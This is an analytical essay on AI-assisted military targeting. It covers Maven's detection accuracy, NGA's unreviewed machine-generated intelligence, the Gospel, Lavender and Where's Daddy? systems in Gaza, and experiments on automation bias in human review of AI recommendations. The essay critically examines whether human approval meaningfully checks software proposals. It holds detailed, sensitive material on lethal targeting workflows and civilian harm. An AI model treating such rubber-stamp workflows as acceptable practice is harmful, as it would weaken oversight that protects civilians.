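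"60 per cent of the time" could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 tanks in the images. The other 40 would have no yellow box, so a person who checks only the boxes would never learn of them. It could also mean that 60 of every 100 boxes labelled "tank" contained a tank, in which case a careful reviewer could throw out the other 40. If the reviewer is careless, this second kind of error is more dangerous to civilians, because it labels tractors and buses as tanks.

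Even on the first reading, a detector that is worse than an analyst can find more tanks, because it can examine all the footage. Analysts who find 84 per cent of the tanks in the footage they watch, but have time for only half of it, will find 42 of every 100, while Maven would find 60. Assuming the tanks are spread evenly across the footage, the analysts would have to watch about 71 per cent of it to match Maven. Bredenkamp told Congress in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* that the volume of data NGA takes in will more than triple by the 2032 fiscal year, which will probably strengthen the case for letting software look first.

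People have sometimes caught the software's failures. Probasco reports that operators in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when they noticed a loss of accuracy. On another occasion, soldiers saw performance drop as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. These examples of human oversight count against the idea that users simply accept whatever the software shows them. Such oversight may be easier in an exercise, where the organisers know where the practice targets are, than in a war, where nobody has that information.

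The 2024 comparison is now too old to describe the current models, and nobody seems to have published a newer one. NGA has since drawn up formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", a summary sheet for each model, and has accredited two models, one of them in Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Without published results, outsiders know only that the models passed. The findings of the Department of War inspector general's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* are classified, as is its one recommendation, which remains open. Feinberg wrote in his memo that the new status would ensure rigorous testing. CSIS maintain that the platform speeds up targeting without losing analytical rigour, but they cite no accuracy test.

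### Intelligence that no person has checked

In some cases NGA leaves out the human check. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, said in June 2025 that the agency had created a standard notice for intelligence products generated entirely by software. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the notice reads that the product "has not been touched by human hands". A longer extract reposted on the website Station HYPO adds that such products were already circulating at the highest levels of the US government.

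According to Whitworth, NGA was already using wholly machine-generated intelligence in June 2025, though some accounts say it planned to start by June 2026. The agency may have planned a wider roll-out for 2026, but there seems to be no public confirmation that one took place.

It is also unclear whether any of these products propose targets, because a note that three ships have left a harbour would carry the same label as a list of rocket launchers. If a product did list a launcher, the commander reading it would be the first person to assess the claim, and would probably have less time and less training in imagery than the analyst who used to do it. The label at least gives the commander a reason to ask for a second look.

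Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said on 16 June 2026 that computer vision goes through images first and helps analysts know which ones to look at, and that analysts then interpret the contents. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, the agency feeds the analysts' observations back into its AI systems to improve them. This should help correct wrong labels, but it will help less with objects in images that analysts never open.

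### Where a person has to act

In the sequence that Stanley demonstrated, people have to act at several points before anyone orders the strike.

The analyst who checks a label sees an image with a yellow box and can bring up data from other sensors for the same spot, but the reasons for the detection are harder to see. The soldier whom Manson described clicking "accept" was an Army artillery targeter who had been sceptical of the software at first, and GZERO Media reports that he had little insight into why it had flagged each target. This may not matter much for a vehicle in the open, since he could see for himself whether it was a tank. It matters more for a warehouse, or for a pattern that a language model has drawn from hundreds of detections, because the image alone doesn't show whether the software is right.

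Someone must then decide whether the confirmed object should become a target. That person sees it on the map, among friendly forces and other detections. Probasco notes that the platform adjusts the screen and the available data to each user's role and clearance. An analyst and a commander who approve the same target may therefore have looked at different evidence, so their two approvals may be a weaker check than they appear.

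The strike planner chooses from a ranked list of aircraft and batteries. The planner can presumably pick a lower-ranked option, but the list won't include an aircraft that is missing from the platform's data.

The officer who gives the order sees a request that other people and the software have already put together. These decisions can be combined. According to OODA Loop's account of the 2020 exercise, the soldiers confirmed the tank and the system then messaged the rocket launcher, so confirming the label seems to have also served as approval to pass on the target. The launcher's crew would still have had to fire. The number of people who must agree to a strike thus depends partly on how a command sets up its workflow. The former defence official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the military began to run its targeting from the platform, instead of using it to suggest targets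 for people to review. Stanley went from detection to strike on one system in his demonstration, which suggests that the software for this already exists.

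## The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?

Maven's detectors look for objects with a recognisable shape, such as tanks and rocket launchers. Software that proposes people or their homes as targets has to work from indirect signs, because membership of an armed group can't be recognised by shape. Israel has reportedly used three such systems in Gaza. The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, Lavender scores people for likely membership of an armed group, and Where's Daddy? alerts an officer when a marked person is at home.

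The war in Gaza began after militants led by Hamas, which governed the territory, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240 on 7 October 2023. Most public knowledge of the three systems comes from Israeli intelligence officers who talked to journalists anonymously, since Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. The Israeli military disputes important parts of their accounts.

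### The Gospel

Dwoskin described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) in a December 2024 investigation for The Washington Post. It combines estimates from hundreds of smaller algorithms, which search a shared store of intercepted communications, satellite images and social media data, and produces coordinates for tunnels, rockets and other targets. For example, one algorithm searched thousands of satellite images for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said the algorithm cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, the military's list of locations to attack.

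An analyst can judge a picture of fabric over fresh digging, but a house is harder to judge. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its sister outlet Local Call, cites intelligence sources who said that the Gospel also recommends the private homes of suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, offers an outsider's guess at how this works, based on public descriptions. If many reports about one militant mention the same address, the software might point the analyst to that address, which will often be his family's home.

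Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 11-day war of May 2021 the machine produced 100 a day. The air force hit about 1,500 targets in that war, and a commander in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, credited data science with 450 of them. The share was apparently much higher in 2023. On 2 November the military announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, and eight days later it put the total for the war so far at 15,000. "Helped" could mean anything from finding a building to updating the file on one that analysts had known about for years.

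There is fairly good evidence that the Gospel steered the use of force by supplying more targets. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks of the 2014 war and ten days of the 2021 war. The target bank ran low again in 2023, and two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that the Gospel refilled it, so the bombing could continue without a break. Without the software, the army would probably have had to slow the bombing or find targets another way. It could have relaxed its criteria and had people draw up longer lists, though probably not as fast.

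### How Lavender scores a person

Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), another joint investigation with Local Call. According to his sources, the military gave the software data on known Hamas or Islamic Jihad operatives, and the software learned what features they shared. It then looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

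People familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that a person's score could rise if he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Only the last comes close to direct evidence of membership. The other two are also true of many civilians in wartime, when people flee their homes and lose or share their phones.

A high rating means that someone's data resemble those of known operatives. A rating of 80 would mean an 80 per cent chance of membership only if about 80 of every 100 people with that rating were members. The military has not published a check of this.

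The rating also depends on whom the developers counted as operatives. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Software trained on the calls of rescue workers labelled as operatives will give high scores to people who communicate like rescue workers. Other officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people who had acquired an operative's old phone.

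Operatives are also rare, which makes them hard to identify. Israel estimated that Gaza had about 30,000 Hamas members, or 1.3 per cent of the population. If software scored all 2.3 million residents and wrongly marked 1 per cent of the non-members, it would mark about 23,000 people by mistake, nearly as many as the estimated number of members.

### Where's Daddy?

Where's Daddy? is one of several programs that, according to +972 Magazine, track thousands of people at once and alert a targeting officer when one of them enters his home. Human Rights Watch (2024) is more cautious, writing that the tool "purports to determine" when a target is in a particular place, often the presumed family home. That caution seems right, because one of Abraham's sources said that the military had no fully reliable way to tell which phone belonged to whom. If an alert relies on a phone's location, the person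 who has just come home may be someone other than the target, such as his brother.

People choose whom the program tracks. In the first two weeks they entered several thousand names, including all members of Hamas's special forces and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Later, according to one source, they added everyone Lavender had marked. Another officer said he once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision.

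The alert can change who dies even if it does not affect who is on the list. A man bombed at home at night is likely to die with his family, whereas at a firing position he might die alone or with other fighters. According to UN figures for the first month, 6,120 of the dead, more than half of the total, came from 1,340 families. This fits the officers' account, but any heavy bombing of crowded housing kills whole families, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how many strikes followed an alert. Abraham also reported that strikes on homes sometimes missed the target because he had left and nobody had checked.

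### What the six officers said

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked firsthand with AI-generated targets. Some of his best-known claims are supported by more testimony than others.

Four officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One of the six, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said this was a peak and that the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative.

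B. is the only source for the 20-second review, although +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributed it to "intelligence officers" later the same month. B. was also describing only one stage of the process, because someone still had to estimate civilian harm before a strike. He said he did dozens of the 20-second reviews a day, but even 90 would take only half an hour of his working day.

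Several sources said that the only identity check for supposed junior militants was whether the target was male. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant that the software had probably made a mistake. This check could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

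The error rate of about 10 per cent comes from the military's own test about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. According to the sources, the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

The officers' dates are hard to reconcile. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, it was ending just as the army approved the use of unchecked lists. But another source said that the tracking programs came to include everyone on Lavender's lists only some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. The officers may have served in different units or misremembered the order of events. If E. is right, the least careful reviews may have led to far fewer strikes than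 the figure of 37,000 suggests.

Some of the officers defended the practice. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another source argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. Their account of how little checking took place is more credible because they were not trying to discredit the practice.

### The arithmetic

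At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. The last column of this table divides the work among 300 soldiers, the number The Washington Post gives for the staff of the military's target centre early in the war.

| Time per person | Total hours for 37,000 people | Hours for each of 300 soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.7 |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 62 |
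| 5 hours | 185,000 | 617 |

A half-hour review of each person on the list would have taken each soldier about eight 8-hour shifts. An army could do that, so a shortage of staff does not fully explain a 20-second check, although the soldiers did have other work, including vetting the Gospel's proposals. A five-hour review of each person would have taken them eleven weeks without a day off, and many of the addresses would have been out of date by then.

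An error rate of 10 per cent would mean that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. The sample may also have come from a shorter list with higher scores. The error rate for all 37,000 would then probably be higher, because lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known operatives and are more likely to be marked by mistake.

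The list's size is another reason to doubt that the error rate stayed at 10 per cent. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people on it were operatives, that made 33,300, more than Israel's estimate of all the Hamas members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad could explain some of the difference, but the list would still have had to include nearly everyone in both groups. It seems more likely that the error rate was higher when the list was longest, or that the army was using a wider definition of "operative" by then. B. said the definition was at times so broad that the list included police officers and civil defence staff. Whether these people count as errors depends on whether the test was for any affiliation with Hamas or for membership of its military wing, and Abraham's article describes it both ways.

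Most of the 37,000 people on the list cannot have been individually targeted by 10 November 2023, because Israel had by then attacked 15,000 targets of every kind, including tunnels, launchers and empty high-rises. According to the officers, a marked man was struck only if he was at home, in a building low enough for a cheap unguided bomb to destroy, with no more civilians around him than the rules then allowed. The 3,700 is therefore not an estimate of people killed by mistake. It also leaves out the relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified militants.

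### The military's answer

In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) say it is completely false that the Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to strike targets unlawfully. They describe Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence on operatives of armed groups, and say that staff regularly update and verify it. They also say analysts are not allowed to identify someone as a target solely because he is in the database.

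The military says its procedures require several human decisions before a strike. A trained analyst must examine the intelligence independently and establish that the person or building meets the legal definition of a target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. Staff from other professions then give legal and operational advice, and an operational commander, who is not one of the analysts, decides whether to attack. Someone must also weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each strike separately. The procedures do not allow strikes on a whole category of people.

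The military also argues that the tools prevent mistakes. Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides them among civilians, so the facts about one man may be scattered over many sources. A database that brings them together could show an analyst that a phone was passed to someone else last month, which a hurried search might miss. The argument is reasonable, and critics who compare Lavender with a perfect analyst tend to overlook it, but how strong it is depends on whether analysts had time to read what the database showed them.

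These statements mostly describe what the rules require. The officers said the army relaxed its requirements early in the war, and a description of the rules can't settle whether it did. The military's reply to press questions in April 2024, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), calls some of the claims "baseless in fact" and attributes others to a flawed understanding of its directives, without specifying which are which. It gives no figure for how long a review took, and Elliott points out that the military has not explicitly denied the 20-second review.

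The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", but this denial is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the commander of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that rates people by their similarity to known militants, with staff then setting a threshold. He does not appear to have named Lavender, so he could have meant another system, but even then the denial would be wrong. Three people familiar with the Israeli systems also told The Washington Post that Lavender scores people on how likely they are to be militants. Lavender may well be a database, but it very probably includes predictions about who is a militant.

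### Twenty seconds or five hours

Dwoskin's investigation, which draws on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, supports parts of both accounts. Her sources said that analysts at the target centre spent from three minutes to five hours vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender. Before the war, the military required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, and it reduced this to one at the outset of the war. By their account, most reviews took much longer than 20 seconds, and an analyst normally had to find something the software had not supplied.

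But one soldier told her that poorly trained staff in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times staff only had to confirm that the target was male. He thought halving the checks was acceptable in wartime, but objected that "they sometimes cut all the work". This matches what Abraham's sources had said eight months earlier. Some of the same people may have talked to both journalists, so the second report may not be independent confirmation.

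Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that the first reports of seconds-long reviews were probably incorrect and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had accepted. They say this in a footnote to an experiment on American cadets and cite only Dwoskin's article for it. The article gives them good grounds to doubt that 20 seconds was typical, but it also reports the male-only check, which B. says takes about 20 seconds. The explanation about commanders does not rule out short reviews either, because commanders who accept a 10 per cent error rate may also decide that a quick check is enough.

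The two time estimates may also measure different things. B.'s estimate is for a voice check on one supposed junior militant. Dwoskin's range includes buildings, and confirming a suspected tunnel could easily take an afternoon. On the same day in October 2023, the review of a junior militant may have been very short and the review of a commander or a tunnel long.

Elliott tried to test the pace of review from outside. The air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. He finds it implausible that so few could have reviewed the strikes diligently. On his figures, each lawyer had nearly 17 minutes per target, which is short for a legal judgement but about 50 times as long as B.'s check. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that not every target file needs a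 lawyer, and that the intelligence and operations staff whom Elliott wants to separate work better together. The calculation is also weak evidence about Lavender, because the army had not yet approved the system's lists for unchecked use.

### The records that would decide it

Both the officers and the military describe people approving targets that software had helped to find, and neither side claims that the software launched strikes by itself. Elliott attributes their remaining differences to the military describing how the tools should work, while the officers describe how people used them in the first weeks. This probably explains the disagreement over review times, but it does not resolve the one over whether Lavender makes predictions.

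The most useful record would be a log of each approval, showing when the analyst opened the person's file, which sources the analyst then checked, and when the analyst approved the target. The Washington Post reported that analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, so the software may have recorded who did. A median review time of 20 seconds with no sources opened would support B.'s account, and a median of half an hour would support the military's. Short times alone would not be conclusive, since an analyst might have studied the person earlier. The papers that went to senior commanders would be less useful because they did not show whether an algorithm or a person had made a recommendation.

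The intelligence directorate's written orders from October to December 2023 would show whether reduced checking was official policy or a breach by some units. The hand-checked sample and the definition of an error used for it would show what the 10 per cent figure meant. To learn how many wrongly marked people died, investigators would also need to match Lavender's lists with the strikes and with later findings about the dead.

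The military has not given outsiders access to any of this. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without such access. Sylvia (2025) agrees that outsiders cannot establish exactly how the systems work, but finds it clear that Israel has used AI to expand and speed up targeting rather than refine it. The military's own figures support the claim that targeting expanded and sped up. Judging whether it also became less accurate would require error rates with and without the software, which the military has not published.

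### After the first months

Sources told +972 Magazine that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. By then most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and most residents had fled, so programs that linked people to houses no longer worked well.

The Associated Press (2025) reviewed internal company data and found that the Israeli military used nearly 200 times as much Microsoft and OpenAI AI in March 2024 as it did before the week leading up to the October attack. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled between then and July. These figures measure its use of commercial services for all purposes, so they don't show how often the Gospel or Lavender proposed a target.

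## When human approval is a decision and when it is a formality

Approval is nominal when the rules require it but it adds no independent check of the proposal. It is substantive when the reviewer has the time, information and authority to find an error and refuse. Both kinds put a human in the loop and can leave the same entry in a log, so telling them apart requires examining the reviewer's circumstances and then how many errors reviewers catch in those circumstances.

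### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an analyst receives the rocket warehouse as a nominated target, with a high score, a satellite picture and a note that trucks arrive at night. Five conditions determine whether her approval can be a decision rather than a formality.

How much time a reviewer needs depends on what she has to check. A minute may be enough to see that the system has labelled a timber lorry as a launcher, but not to find out who has been using a building since the spring. The 20-second reviews that one Israeli officer described would allow little more than listening to a voice on a phone.

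She also needs information that the system did not supply. If everything she knows about the warehouse comes from the nomination, she can check that the score, picture and note are consistent, but they could be consistent and still be wrong. An intercepted call or a report from someone in the town might show that the trucks carry furniture. Asking the software again is a poor substitute. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson mentions that users can have a model check its own answer before they see it. That may catch a slip, but a model that has misread the truck traffic will be checking its conclusion against the same data.

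An analyst who understands how the system fails knows where to spend her time. If she knows that the detector confuses lorries with launchers in snow, for example, she can look hardest at the winter pictures. It also helps her to know which items came from a model. Sandboxx describes the AI in Maven as somewhat invisible to the user, which is convenient but could leave her unsure whether a colleague or an algorithm put a mark on the map.

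A reviewer has the authority to refuse a strike if she can take a warehouse off the target list or delay the strike until better evidence arrives. If she can only correct the label on a truck, someone else would have to stop the strike.

Finally, the officer must be able to refuse without being penalized. A formal right to say no means little if her commander counts targets per shift or remembers who slowed things down. There is little public evidence on this for the American forces fighting Iran, and their leaders have sent mixed signals. Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026) reported that Admiral Cooper told his commanders in writing that a force faithful to the law is "more lethal, not less". His spokesman called the memo a general reminder. Cooper sent it after Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made remarks that played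 down or disparaged the traditional restraints on war. An officer who wants to reject a doubtful target could cite the memo, but she might also wonder whether Cooper's view or Hegseth's will matter more to her career.

These conditions come in degrees, and some can make up for others. With a whole day and her own sources, the analyst could investigate the warehouse from scratch and would hardly need to know how the software fails. But extra time can't make up for a lack of authority, because she could find the error and still be unable to stop the strike. And if she has everything she needs but clicks "approve" without looking, her approval adds no more than that of someone who never had the chance to check.

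### The official case and the reply

Cooper gave the official position in a video on 11 March 2026, saying that humans will always make the final decision. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he added that AI helps staff sift data so that leaders can "cut through the noise". He told a Pentagon briefing on 16 April that "humans are always in the loop", as New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reported. President Trump took the same position in an interview with Time, quoted by Good Morning America (2026). He said he wouldn't let AI make lethal decisions and that a president should make them, "assuming he's competent". Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguish between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them.

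Critics sometimes underrate this argument. No public evidence from the Iran war shows that Maven launched a strike without human approval. Faster sifting could also improve human judgement if officers spend the time saved on difficult cases. But Cooper's statement is only about who makes the final decision, so it would be true whether a commander met all five conditions or none.

The pace of the campaign doesn't settle the matter either. Cooper's forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by the day of his video, or roughly 500 a day. Working 16 hours a day, one officer approving all of them would have had just under two minutes per target, while twenty officers sharing the work would have had 38. Central Command has not published how many people could approve targets, and staff had probably prepared many of the fixed targets before the war. Moving targets are more worrying because Manson told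 Bateman that many targets in Iran would have been on the move and may not have been on any list beforehand, so their reviewers could not have relied on months of earlier work.

Critics replied on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses doubted whether human approval is enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Nobody on the list represented the Department of Defense. The witnesses'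 warning is compatible with everything Cooper said, since a person can approve every strike and still be unable to check most of them. But the warning is about what may happen, and evidence that it has happened would have to come from the people who approve the strikes.

The best-known evidence of that kind is Manson's account of the Army targeter who kept clicking "accept". She told GZERO Media that the pace is quietly eroding the military's ability to cross-check. The targeter's behavior fits that view, but it is also consistent with good judgment. If he had checked the first few hundred nominations, found nearly all of them right, and was now looking at tanks in open fields, he may have been correct to accept one after another.

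### Why approval rates prove little

Suppose a system nominates 100 targets, 10 of which are wrong, and two reviewers each reject 10 (all numbers here are invented). One reviewer examines the evidence and rejects 8 of the wrong nominations and 2 correct ones. The other rejects 10 at random and catches 1 error on average, since a tenth of the list is wrong. The table also includes a third reviewer, who approves everything.

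| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations rejected | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 1 on average | 0 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 2 | 9 on average | 0 |
| Targets approved | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Errors among approved targets | 2 (2.2%) | 9 (10%) | 10 (10%) |

The careful reviewer and the random reviewer would show an inspector the same record, a 90 per cent approval rate with ten refusals. But the random reviewer does not, on average, reduce the share of errors in the software's list, and on about one list in three he would catch none. Rejecting more targets at random would not reduce that share either. If he rejected half the list, he would catch five errors on average, and about a tenth of the approved targets would still be wrong.

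A very high approval rate is equally hard to interpret. If only one nomination in 100 is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of them and looks like someone who approves without checking. An army that wanted its review to look stricter could lower the system's threshold for nominating targets, which would add obvious errors for people to reject.

The important measures are how many of the wrong nominations a reviewer stops and how many correct ones she rejects. To count either, someone has to know which nominations were wrong. In war, people often learn this late or never, because a strike can destroy the evidence, but researchers running an experiment know the right answers from the start.

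### Naming aircraft with an adviser

Two experiments with the same design tested how people respond to advice on a military identification task. Horowitz and Kahn ran the larger one in 2022 and published it in 2024. Kahn and colleagues repeated it with cadets. They describe the larger experiment's 9,000 participants as representative samples of adults from seven countries, including the United States, Japan and France, plus urban adults from China and Russia.

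Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they went through ten scenarios with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with parts of the aircraft obscured. They gave a first answer, usually received a recommendation from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

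In the full sample, people were more likely to switch when the adviser was described as well tested. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, followed a pattern that Kahn and colleagues compare to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People who knew more about AI tended to judge better when to trust it, but only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the test's factual questions about AI correctly.

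For the second experiment, in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues recruited 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The exact rates are uncertain because they are 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for civilians in the paper's text, but 14 and 23 per cent in its summary tables. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference.

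The cadets also responded to the adviser's stated reliability. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an army whose test results reflected how well a system performs. But the two advisers in the experiment were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding to the description. The same sensible habit would lead them to trust a real system too much if it were certified as reliable when it was not.

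The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets made such switches in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These rates seem low partly because the researchers apparently divided by all the easier rounds with AI advice, judging by the number of trials, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have been misled. For rounds with wrong advice, their statistical model gives rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

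It isn't clear how much of this gap comes from military training. The cadets were better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians, who did barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But the two groups also differed in nationality, and the surveys were three years apart, a period in which AI changed rapidly. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a small amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues write that they cannot prove training was the cause.

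### Advice from a random robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found people far more willing to defer to AI advice. The researchers reminded all 135 participants in their first experiment that errors could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight greyscale aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory whether the symbol had marked enemies or civilians. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

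The robot agreed or disagreed with participants at random, half the time each. It told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, so there was a human in the loop throughout. When the robot disagreed, participants still reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their decision on whether to fire in 61.9 per cent. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment, with virtual robots that varied in how human they looked, participants again reversed themselves in most cases of disagreement.

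Participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but in the rounds where the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8 per cent of the time. Random advice lowers accuracy because it contains no information about the image. A person who always adopts the robot's answer will be right half the time, like the robot, however good her memory, while a person who ignores it stays at 72 per cent. Anyone who adopts some of its answers without being able to tell which are right ends up in between, and her accuracy falls the more of them she adopts.

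The reported figures also allow a rough estimate of which answers people gave up. In 100 rounds with disagreement, about 72 first answers would be right and 28 wrong. To produce the published rates, participants must have abandoned about 38 of the right answers and corrected about 20 of the wrong ones, which leaves 54 right. They gave up roughly half of their right answers and nearly three-quarters of their wrong ones, so they were not reversing blindly. If they had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy would have fallen to 46 per cent. The fall to 53.8 per cent applies only to the disagreements. When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so accuracy over the whole experiment would have been about 63 per cent.

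Participants who deferred to the robot had started out less confident than those who did not, and were no more confident afterwards. They seem to have let the robot decide because they were unsure, more than because it persuaded them. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred more often.

Holbrook and colleagues state that they did not design the task to resemble real military targeting. Participants could not zoom in, open another source or ask a colleague. Once the symbol disappeared, they could check the robot's opinion only against their memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. In the easier aircraft rounds, by contrast, the picture contained the evidence and participants had a guide to compare it with. This may explain much of the difference between people who mostly resisted wrong advice and people who mostly gave in, though the studies also differed in their participants,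 advisers and methods of counting errors.

If that explanation is right, whether human approval adds a check depends heavily on what the reviewer can see for herself. An analyst looking at a clear picture of a supposed tank is in a situation more like the aircraft task. When an officer is given a man's name and a score but has no time to open the file, the situation is more like the robot experiment, and his approval will probably add little even if he is conscientious.

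### Why a better system may get less scrutiny

Improving the software may weaken the human check. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

A reviewer's experience with the system can explain this, even if she isn't lazy. If a proper check takes five minutes and one nomination in ten is wrong, she finds an error every 50 minutes on average. If one in 100 is wrong, it takes her more than eight hours to find one, and after several days without finding any she will probably start to skim. The comparison in the review also suggests that visible failures matter, because people who have watched a system go wrong have a reason to keep checking.

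Whether the extra trust does harm depends on how much better the system has become. In an invented example, software that is right 90 per cent of the time makes 1,000 nominations. Alert reviewers catch 80 of the 100 errors, and 20 get through. The developers then raise accuracy to 97 per cent, but the reviewers relax and catch only a tenth of the errors. Now 27 of the 30 errors get through, which is worse than before the software improved. At 99 per cent accuracy, the same relaxed reviewers would let 9 of 10 errors through, fewer than the original 20. In this example, the software has to be right nearly 98 per cent of the time to make up for the reviewers' lost attention.

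Relying heavily on an accurate system becomes automation bias only when a reviewer trusts the system more than its record justifies, for instance by ignoring a school sign that she can see in the picture. Manson lists algorithmic drift, a loss of accuracy over time, among the known weaknesses of these models. Reviewers who learned to trust a detector when it was accurate may still be skimming its results after it gets worse.

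### When people wrongly reject the machine

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice that deserves to be followed, gets less attention than automation bias in debates about military AI. Kahn and colleagues point to research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. A wrongly approved strike has victims and a record of who approved it. If an analyst dismisses a correct warning about a rocket launcher, which then fires on a town, people will mostly blame whoever fired the rockets.

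Kahn and colleagues' standard example is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The American cruiser USS Vincennes fired on the airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. Kahn and colleagues base this account on an earlier study that Kahn co-wrote, and they do not explain how the crew came to misread the situation.

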